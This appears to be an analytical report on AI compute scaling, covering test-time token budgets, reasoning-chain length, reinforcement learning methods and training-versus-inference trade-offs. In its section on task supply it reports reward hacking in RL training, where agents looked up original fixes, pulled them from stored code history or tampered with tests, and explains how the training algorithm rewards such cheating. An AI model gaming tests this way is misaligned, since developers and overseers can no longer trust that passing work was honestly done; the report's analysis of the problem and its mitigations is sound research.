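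The table shows the average gain from raising the token budget from its usual level to the largest one tested. The last column gives this gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens, because some budgets rose much more than others.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
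| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench results look almost flat because the budget grew so little, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. These budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens at every step uses 10 million in 100 steps, so reading may account for most of a large budget.

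HealthBench scores barely improved with over 600 times the tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the model resubmit answers added 25 points when it was told whether they were right and 9 points when it was not. On HealthBench, FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro, 92% to 100% of runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, usually with plenty of budget left.

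McFadyen and colleagues also divided the same total budget among ten shorter runs. This raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but added only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks. If the short runs were independent and each had even a 20% chance of success, at least one would succeed 89% of the time. The result on Humanity's Last Exam is far below that, so the runs must often have failed on the same questions.

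Ten short runs therefore helped most on the two benchmarks where an ordinary user would have the most trouble picking out the right answer. The researchers had answer keys and scoring guides, which a patient with ten different replies to a medical question would not have. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

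Newer models also benefit more from large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of tasks the best models complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. AISI also reports that with less than 30 million tokens, no model could complete one simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

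Sources disagree on whether newer models also gain more from each extra token. AISI finds that they do. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, though it also finds that the largest useful token budget has grown. Both findings are consistent with newer models needing fewer tokens for the same work. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-5.5* that GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on three coding tests while using fewer tokens.

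A single benchmark score can be misleading when performance follows curves like these. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, the researcher Noam Brown argues for plotting performance against compute instead, and for safety tests that account for what a model could do with a large but realistic budget.

### Long and short reasoning horizons

Longer thinking can even accompany worse answers. Agarwal and colleagues ran eight open models with 7 billion to 235 billion parameters on three sets of competition mathematics problems (AIME) and one set of graduate-level science questions, generating over 30 billion tokens. For each model, they compared the accuracy of shorter and longer chains of thought, using only problems on which the model had produced both, so that the longer chains did not simply come from harder problems.

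Shorter chains were more accurate on easy problems for every model, but the models differed on hard problems. Agarwal and colleagues call a model long-horizon if its longer chains do better on hard problems, and short-horizon if they do not. The table gives the results for the six reasoning models, along with their AIME 2024 scores when the answer was chosen by a vote across eight attempts and when it came from the first attempt to finish.

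| Model | Horizon | Hard problems, short chains | Hard problems, long chains | AIME 2024, vote of eight | AIME 2024, first to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | short | 61% | 48% | 83% | 87% |
| QwQ-32B | short | 58% | 58% | 83% | 80% |
| DAPO-32B | short | 5% | 5% | 53% | 53% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | long | 48% | 53% | 80% | 77% |
| R1-32B | long | 33% | 34% | 80% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | long | 22% | 45% | 90% | 40% |

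Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, an algorithm that penalises mistakes unevenly depending on the length of the answer. Alibaba trained Qwen3 with GSPO, which stays stable over longer chains. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Only Qwen3-32B shows a large benefit from long chains, and R1-32B, which was trained on R1's outputs, fell into the other group by one percentage point.

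The comparison also doesn't prove that long thinking causes errors. An attempt that has gone wrong may run longer because the model is still searching for a solution, and cutting it short would save money without making the answer right. The practical advice is still sound: a vote over many attempts when compute is plentiful, and when it is scarce, either the first answer to finish from a short-horizon model or a single complete run from a long-horizon model. However, the longest chains in these experiments were about 32,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about the multi-million-token runs of 2026.

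### Thinking beyond the training budget

Reasoning models learn to use long chains of thought during reinforcement learning. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) distinguishes between models that improve only up to the amount of compute per task used in training and models that keep improving beyond it, an ability Tillman calls compute extrapolation. For example, a model trained with chains of up to 100,000 tokens would need this ability to keep improving if a user let it write a million.

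Tillman sets the limit, N, so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. This keeps a single huge task from setting the limit, since a model learns little from one task. Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, so it is 20 if performance rises until the model has used 20 times N on a task. The slope is the actual gain beyond N divided by the gain predicted from the curve below N. If a model scores 60% at N and the curve predicts 70% at ten times N, an actual score of 66% gives a slope of 0.6. A slope of 1 means the model uses the extra compute as well as it did within its training range, and a slope of 0 means the extra compute does not improve performance.

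Tillman argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could not extrapolate in this way, and that AI companies began to master it only within the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. AISI's findings in cybersecurity fit that account. Until recently, larger budgets rarely changed the results because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, newer models have made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

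But AISI's baseline was the budget that evaluators normally allow, while N depends on the budgets used in training, which AI companies don't disclose. If a company had trained its newer models on tasks of 50 million tokens, outsiders would see the same improvement without any extrapolation. The useful budget has clearly grown. It has probably also outgrown the training budget, but outsiders cannot confirm that.

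Looped transformers allow a cleaner test, since researchers know how many loops they used in training. *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026) reports that every model tested did best with the same number of loops it was trained with, and that one trained with nine loops did much worse with twelve. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) finds that extra loops can help with harder problems, but only within a limited range.

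Written reasoning has an advantage here because a model can split a long job into pieces no larger than those it was trained on, summarise its findings and continue from the summary. Tillman expects better handling of long contexts and larger teams of agents to raise both the ceiling and the slope, and thinks that in many cases the ceiling may already be thousands of times N or higher. If that is right, a company can get results well beyond anything its model produced in training by paying for more test-time compute, and safety tests run on small budgets will miss some of what a model can do.

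### Paying for one hard problem

In July 2026, Anthropic described such a case in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*. Its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures designed to resist forgery by quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model use.

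Spending $100,000 on an ordinary question would be excessive, but a flaw in a proposed national standard has to be found only once. Cryptography also suits heavy spending because experts can check an attack much more easily than they can find one. However, the $100,000 covers only the project that succeeded. If only one such project in ten succeeds, each success costs $1 million. METR describes this calculation as cost-of-pass, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success.

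Epoch AI calculates that a request to Claude Opus 5 that reuses 100,000 tokens of earlier context, adds 1,000 more and produces 1,000 tokens of output costs about 8 cents. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, an agent would make 21,600 such requests in 60 hours and spend less than $2,000. The HAWK project's bill was higher, so it must have used a more expensive model, longer contexts, many agents at once or some combination of these.

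### Delay

More money can buy more parallel attempts, but it does much less to speed up a single chain of thought. Agarwal and colleagues therefore count total tokens separately from sequential tokens, the longest run of tokens that must be written one after another. Voting across eight QwQ-32B attempts used 106,000 tokens in total but only 18,300 in sequence. At 100 tokens a second, a chain of a million tokens takes almost three hours and one of 100 million takes more than 11 days. Looping also adds delay. *LoopCoder-v2* notes that every extra loop is another full pass through the shared blocks and, in standard designs, takes more memory.

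Models also have to process long chains of thought and long records of past work. In a standard transformer, each token draws on all the tokens before it through attention, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for attention. In September 2026, Epoch AI sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens to four models, with reasoning switched off, and timed how long each took to begin its answer. The table shows the extra wait for each additional 10,000 tokens. The figures for 10 million tokens are extrapolations, since none of these models can yet accept prompts that long.

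| Model | At 100,000 tokens | At 1 million tokens | At 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.07 s | 0.22 s | 1.66 s |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.14 s | 0.32 s | 2.20 s |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.13 s | 0.13 s | 0.13 s |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.22 s | 0.22 s | 0.22 s |

By Epoch AI's fitted curves, the difference hardly matters at today's limit of about a million tokens, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 would both take about 23 seconds to begin responding. At 10 million tokens, Sol would take about 19 minutes and Opus less than 4. The measurements for Opus were noisy, so its straight-line fit is less certain than Sonnet's.

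In practice, agents store much of the computation from reading to avoid repeating it at every step, and they summarize their records as they go. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, summarizes by default before the context reaches 272,000 tokens. Summarizing keeps costs and delays down but can leave out a detail that matters later. Models that need less compute to read long texts could keep the full record instead, and OpenAI appears to be moving that way. Epoch AI found that the part of the delay that grows with the square of the text's length was 59% smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol, although GPT-6 Astra's delay still curves upward much as GPT-6 Sol's did.

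## Reinforcement learning: how models learn to use long thinking

Reinforcement learning trains a base model to use long chains of thought to solve problems. The model learns only from tasks it can already solve some of the time, so the results depend on the quality of the base model. Because most of the chips in a training run are generating attempts at these tasks, the cost of the run depends on the price of inference.

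### One training step

The best-known algorithm is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). A verifier scores a group of rollouts for the same task, and the training program subtracts the group's average score from each rollout's score to get that rollout's advantage. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those in rollouts with a negative advantage less likely.

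Suppose two of eight rollouts succeed, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. The average score is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure has −0.25. GRPO usually divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. This division gives rare successes more weight, so a single success in eight would get +2.65.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so a successful rollout's false starts gain probability along with its good steps. Over many tasks, habits more common in successful rollouts, such as checking a result or dropping a failing approach, become more likely. The algorithm also limits how far one update can change the probability of any token, because a few lucky rollouts could otherwise distort the model.

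Longer thinking spreads in the same way if longer rollouts succeed more often. Developers then try to control the length. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes a model that learned to reason without first imitating another model's reasoning. Microsoft AI raised the maximum rollout length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. For most of the run, it also reduced the reward for long answers, with a stronger penalty on problems the model usually solved. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that, under a similar penalty, the model first improved on some tests by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems in far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further.

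### Tasks within reach

If all eight rollouts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the compute spent on them. The table shows how often a group contains at least one success and one failure, assuming independent attempts.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Useful groups of 8 | Useful groups of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 12% |
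| 1% | 8% | 72% |
| 5% | 34% | 99.9% |
| 25% | 90% | nearly 100% |

If a better base model raises the success rate on a hard task from 0.1% to 5%, a group of eight attempts is about 42 times as likely to include a success that the model can learn from. Larger groups also help, but they take more compute.

Microsoft saves compute by first having the model attempt each problem 16 times. If between 5% and 80% of those attempts succeed, it generates a group of 128 attempts and trains on them only if between 10% and 80% succeed. The model therefore gets no direct training on problems it solves less than 10% of the time. It has to improve on easier problems before it can train on these, and a stronger base model needs less improvement to reach that point.

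Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, measured this dependence in chess, where it was practical to vary both stages. They pre-trained small language models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single best move. Pre-training loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models with more pre-training also improved faster. As the compute budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, showed the same benefits from longer pre-training.

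### Training made largely of inference

Under the approximations in the first section, learning from a token takes three times as many FLOP as generating it. Yet in Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips generated rollouts and 768 updated the model. Generation uses chips less efficiently because a model writes one token at a time, and Microsoft names the memory needed to store long texts as the main bottleneck. The filters also discard many rollouts, so the model generates more tokens than it learns from.

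If engineers doubled generation speed, the same job would need 2,048 chips for rollouts and 2,816 in total, 42% fewer than before. Much of the work that makes a model cheaper to serve to customers therefore also makes the next round of training cheaper.

Waiting is another inefficiency, since the longest rollout in a batch can hold up the rest. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) had some chips keep generating rollouts while others updated the model, and reached about the same final performance with much less compute. However, some rollouts then come from an outdated version of the model. Microsoft discards rollouts that are more than eight updates old. Long rollouts, usually on the hardest problems, are the most likely to become outdated.

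### How the returns scale

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for a law like the one for pre-training. They fitted the success rate R after compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, close to a value reported for the paper's own method, ScaleRL, the model achieves half the gain at C_mid, 80% at twice that compute, 94% at four times and 99% at ten times. Beyond that, more compute adds almost nothing unless something raises the ceiling.

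For a model with 8 billion parameters, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training closely predicted results over the next 50,000. These results were on new problems from the same mathematics collection, so the predictions are a much weaker guide to general ability. The curve's ceiling also varied with the training method. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer rollouts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

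Microsoft AI and Meta both describe a straight line instead, with performance rising by the same amount each time training is multiplied by a given factor. Microsoft reports this over thousands of steps, and Meta also finds steady gains on tasks outside the training set. The two shapes are compatible because the middle of an S-curve looks straight on a logarithmic scale. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs and could barely tell which fit better. When they continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the run on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on mathematics and code began to level off. The company charts are good evidence that reinforcement learning was still producing gains at those training budgets, but they cannot show where performance would level off.

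Long training runs also break down. Early in Microsoft's work, small numerical differences built up between the software that generated rollouts and the software that trained the model on them, until performance collapsed. The team recovered by training a fresh copy of the model on about a million successful rollouts from the failed run and continuing from there. It used the same method to carry progress over to newer base models.

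### Creating abilities or drawing them out

Researchers dispute how much reinforcement learning adds to the base model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. They reasoned that if training created new abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the base model at every value of k.

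The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems it rarely solved and found at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of them. They concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation from a stronger model did add new ways of reasoning.

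A hypothetical example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. After training, it solves 70 of them 90% of the time and never solves the other 30. Its score with one attempt rises from 5% to 63%, but the share of problems it solves at least once in 128 attempts falls from almost 100% to 70%.

The best-known reply is ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues. According to Khatri and colleagues, the study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mix of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that ProRL kept gaining on some difficult tasks but reached a plateau on others.

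Experiments by Cheng and colleagues in 2026 explain much of this variation. Training on mathematics usually raised scores with one attempt and lowered them with 1,024, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On BoxNet, a planning task the base model rarely solved, training raised both scores, from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods the base and trained models used on 240 questions. The trained model used fewer methods per question, but 12.7% of its answers used one that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model might have produced many of those methods if given a thousand attempts instead of 16.

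*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a noticeable share of the problems the base model could not solve became solvable during training. When updates came only from problems with no success in eight rollouts, the score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's. Under GRPO, the model starts to learn from such a problem only once a later rollout succeeds. Training on easier problems could lower the 256-attempt score. In chess, Shen and colleagues found that training on easy puzzles mostly reinforced moves the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, along with some wrong ones.

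Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, offer an explanation that fits these results. They trained a small network to recognise images from common and rare classes, then applied GRPO. Training on the common classes narrowed the range of images the network could classify, while training on the rare ones widened it at first, until the network began to forget the common ones. On this account, gains show in a field the base model hardly knows because there is little to forget, whereas in mathematics forgetting can hide them.

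Part of the dispute is over what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model would fail however often it tried. But a language model normally gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability, so almost nothing can pass that test. Under this strict definition, training that raises a success rate from one in a million to one in ten only draws out an existing ability, even though the ability is new for any user. The 2026 evidence supports the middle position that RLVR can add abilities that are new in practice on hard problems, but that with ordinary mixes of tasks it mostly makes known solutions reliable.

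*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts help most on problems a model solves only occasionally. When narrowing leaves a model unable to solve those problems, the model becomes less useful for search at test time, even if its first answers improve. This may be one reason newer models in the AISI-led study gained less from dividing a token budget among ten runs.

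### Ord's efficiency argument

Toby Ord argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that reinforcement learning gives a model very little information for the compute it uses. During most of pre-training, each token supplies about 3 bits of information. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a whole rollout supplies at most 1 bit, the final pass or fail, whether it is 10,000 tokens long or, for an agent, a million. Ord estimates that a model gets 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training this way than from pre-training.

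A pass/fail verdict on a model's attempt carries one bit of information only if the model succeeds half the time. It carries about 0.8 bits at a success rate of 25% and about 0.08 bits at 1%.

Ord acknowledges that the figures are upper bounds on what a model could learn, that partial credit can supply more than one bit, and that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether a proof works, for example, matters more to a mathematician than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Another objection is that if reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times the compute for the same information, its line on a logarithmic chart would shift to the right but rise just as steeply. The line would flatten only if information per FLOP kept falling, as it may when tasks and rollouts grow longer.

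A second essay, Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, uses OpenAI's published charts for its reasoning models to estimate that it takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. A forum version, *How Well Does RL Scale*, extends the comparison to pre-training. Other researchers had estimated that 100 times the training compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, is worth 1,000 times the inference compute. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference, so an equal step would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute. This chain of rough estimates starts from a few charts of early reasoning models, and the gain from more reinforcement learning compute is not fixed, since better base models learn faster.

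Ord concludes that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer and more expensive thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast, and that harder tasks often need more steps anyway. If so, the expense would be greatest for the newest abilities and would fall over time.

Ord also expects reinforcement learning to produce deep but narrow skills, whereas pre-training improved models at thousands of tasks nobody had targeted. Results so far show that some skills clearly carry over to other subjects, but not reliably. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen and a Gemma model the same mathematics training, and on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse. Microsoft AI found that practice on science and mathematics helped with software tasks, but that practice on software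 tasks did not affect performance in science and mathematics.

### After the cheap increases

Reinforcement learning initially used very little compute compared with pre-training. Khatri and colleagues put it at 3.75% of pre-training compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model. They also cite a more than tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from o1 to o3 and a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4, which reportedly used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

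The first increases in reinforcement learning add little to total training compute because it started so small relative to pre-training. If pre-training takes 100 units of compute, reinforcement learning at R1-Zero's share takes 3.75. Ten times as much takes 37.5 and raises the total by only a third. The next tenfold increase takes 375 and makes the total 3.5 times as large. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training, it cannot grow much faster than the whole training budget.

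If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings a similar gain, the gains then arrive more slowly. A company that had been increasing this compute tenfold every six months, but whose budget grows fivefold a year, would now need about 17 months for each tenfold increase, which is about a third of the earlier pace. Better methods, cheaper inference and stronger base models can make up some of the difference. Part of the rapid progress of 2024 and 2025 was therefore a one-time gain from expanding a small stage of training, and extending that pace to 2030 would be a mistake.

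### Good tasks run short

More compute also requires more tasks at the right level of difficulty. Software tasks are among the easier to collect, because programmers have left millions of public records of problems and their fixes. Microsoft AI started from pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) and tried to turn each into an environment, a working copy of the program with a problem to solve and hidden tests to check the solution.

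| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Public pull requests | 102 million |
| Accepted, small enough, with tests and a linked description of the problem | 4.87 million |
| Program successfully built | 2.08 million |
| Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it | 745,452 |
| Environment and grading verified | 265,617 |

About one in 380 survived. AI agents did much of the work, including building the programs and rewriting vague descriptions. Microsoft also used language models to generate more than 150 artificial environments with 130,000 tasks, such as booking travel or managing stock. Models can therefore help relieve the shortage, but mainly where a program can check the result.

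As a model improves, it also runs out of useful training problems. Microsoft's filter drops a problem once more than 80% of attempts succeed, and Khatri and colleagues permanently removed problems at a 90% success rate. The developer must keep finding harder problems, which tend to take longer to write, check and attempt.

Faulty tasks can waste compute or, worse, lead to reward hacking, in which a model obtains the reward without doing the intended work. Microsoft's agents searched the internet for the original fix, retrieved it from the program's stored history or tampered with the tests. GRPO reinforces such a rollout as strongly as an honest success. If two rollouts in a group of eight succeed and one of them cheated, half of the positive reinforcement goes to cheating. If a task is too hard for any honest attempt to succeed, a single cheating rollout gets all of it. Hacking is therefore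 most damaging on the difficult problems that developers most want the model to learn from.

Microsoft restricted internet access, deleted the later history, restored the test files before grading and used language models to look for suspicious rollouts. Some tricks, such as altering the testing software, remained difficult to block. When the team retrains a fresh copy of the model on earlier rollouts, it can leave out those that involved cheating, so some of the compute already spent on the run isn't wasted.

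## How pre-training and test-time compute replace and strengthen each other

A developer who wants better answers can train a better base model or run the existing model for longer on each question. On many tasks either works within a limited range, and the developer can choose the cheaper one. On hard tasks each makes the other more valuable, because extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of answering correctly.

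### Exchange rates

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), an early study of this trade-off, Andy Jones trained many programs to play the board game Hex and compared those of equal strength. A program trained with ten times the compute needed only about one-fifteenth of the test-time compute to play equally well, up to the point where it was doing almost no search.

In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Villalobos and Atkinson studied the trade-off between training and inference compute in language models and other systems. The rate of exchange varied by technique and field. As a rule of thumb, they expected each technique to cut either training or inference compute by a factor of about ten while raising the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. They made an exception for tasks where answers are easy to check and failures are harmless, such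 as writing formal proofs or programs with automatic tests. For these tasks, they thought a developer could usefully use up to a million times more inference compute.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* draws on both studies and concludes that increasing inference compute tenfold often improves performance as much as increasing pre-training compute 3- to 10-fold. Jones's figure for Hex corresponds to about a 7-fold increase in pre-training compute.

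Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that how well test-time compute can replace pre-training depends on the difficulty of the problem. They compared a small language model given extra test-time compute with a model about 14 times larger on mathematics problems, keeping total compute equal. The small model could outperform the larger one on problems it already solved some of the time. On the hardest problems, extra test-time compute helped very little, and more pre-training was the better use of the compute.

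Reasoning models trade training compute for test-time compute at a similar rate. MIRI compared models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller. If both groups had followed the Chinchilla ratio, the models with less training would have about a third of the parameters, and their inference compute would be four or five times as high.

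These rates hold only over a limited range, which Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* puts at a few orders of magnitude. Returns diminish beyond that range in either direction, so a developer can't replace a modern base model with a tiny one and a very long chain of thought.

### The lifetime cost of a model

The exchange rates also leave out how often people will use the model. If T is the number of tokens the model processes in use, its lifetime compute is

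6ND + 2NT = 2N(3D + T)

Pre-training and inference use equal compute when a model processes three times as many tokens at inference as it did in pre-training. For Chinchilla, that would be 4.2 trillion inference tokens. Tokens from reinforcement learning rollouts also count as inference tokens.

Training compute and inference compute are both proportional to N. A smaller network needs more training text to reach the same loss, but it uses less compute for each token at inference. The table shows this tradeoff, calculated with Epoch AI's unrounded constants for the Chinchilla law. All four models have the same predicted loss, and the top row is Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters. Compute is in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

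| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Lifetime, T = 1 trillion | Lifetime, T = 10 trillion | Lifetime, T = 100 trillion | Lifetime, T = 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.59 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 14.6 | 141 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 0.77 | 0.84 | 1.5 | 7.8 | 71 |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 5.9 | 42 |
| 14 billion | 140 trillion | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 | 40 |

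The 70-billion-parameter model needs the least total compute of the four at 1 trillion tokens of use, the 35-billion model at 10 trillion, the 20-billion model at 100 trillion and the 14-billion model at 1,000 trillion. Halving the network takes 30% more training compute. Cutting it to a fifth takes about 20 times as much as the original, and by this formula no network below roughly 11 billion parameters could match Chinchilla, however much text it was trained on. The last row lies far outside the range of the experiments behind the constants, so it is more useful as a sign of how steeply training compute rises than as a forecast.

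Longer thinking moves a developer down this table because each answer uses more tokens. The 20-billion-parameter model takes more compute to train than the 70-billion-parameter model, but it saves that much compute in use after generating about 14 trillion tokens. It reaches that point after about 27 billion answers of 500 tokens, or about 270 million answers of 50,000 tokens.

Companies do train small models this way. The smallest version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 2 trillion tokens, or about 290 per parameter. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was trained on 8 trillion, or nearly 900 per parameter. However, Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes that the compute needed to process a token is proportional to model size only when the context is short.

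### A joint law for training and repeated attempts

The lifetime calculation assumes that the developer is aiming for a certain loss and that the model answers each question once. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. If a model will attempt each question many times, a smaller model also gets more attempts for the same money, and the developer can choose model size, amount of training text and number of attempts together.

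They measured success by pass@k and added a term for k, the number of attempts, to the Chinchilla formula:

average of −log(pass@k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

G and γ are constants that describe how quickly extra attempts help. Training compute, 6ND, has a fixed upper limit. Test-time compute, 2Nk for each token position in the answer, is also fixed, so a model with half the parameters gets twice the attempts. A separate version of the law predicts pass@k and accounts for how much questions vary in difficulty.

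Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 small models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on about 50 million to 120 billion tokens of web text. They trained 21 of these themselves, because existing collections had no models as heavily overtrained as those the law predicted would be best. The eight tests were simple enough for small base models and covered knowledge, reasoning and language.

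Under both versions of the law, the best model is far smaller than Chinchilla's ratio implies and is trained on far more text. The team fitted the laws to only the other 85 models and used them to predict the results of the 21. The average error was 2.8% for the formula above and 8.4% for the alternative, and both sets of predictions were somewhat too optimistic.

The table compares actual models with equal compute for training and equal compute for answering. The numbers of attempts follow from the model sizes.

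| Test | Best overtrained model | Attempts | Pass@k | Best Chinchilla-style model | Attempts | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 37 million | 27 | 49.9% | 455 million | 2 | 27.3% |
| Simple reasoning | 37 million | 27 | 57.9% | 901 million | 1 | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84 million | 12 | 14.6% | 901 million | 1 | 5.8% |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 37 million | 27 | 1.4% | 901 million | 1 | 0.3% |

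At this training budget, the 37-million-parameter model must have seen about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, against Chinchilla's 20.

These results count a question as solved if any attempt is right, so the law describes the best model for tasks where a reliable verifier can pick out the correct attempt. On LAMBADA, one guess from a larger model might be more useful to a user than 27 unchecked guesses from a smaller one.

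The overtrained models kept an advantage after further training, but it was relatively smaller. Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned the models on example questions and answers from three of the tests. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, the best overtrained base model had scored 1.2% against 0.22%. After one form of fine-tuning it scored 56.1% against 29.0%, and after the other, 66.8% against 57.6%. Earlier research had found that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, which would explain the smaller relative advantage.

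The team did not test reinforcement learning, where a small base model may never solve the hard problems it would need to learn from. A company that hopes to prove new theorems has a reason to keep the larger model, while one whose customers mostly want routine code could follow the joint law and train small models for longer.

### Equal loss and unequal ability

Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 show how much capability a developer can add to a base model without improving its pre-training. Kaplan compared base-model loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's variant of the ECI. The table gives the values reported by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Losses can be compared only between models from the same company.

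| Model | Base-model loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Unreleased Anthropic model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

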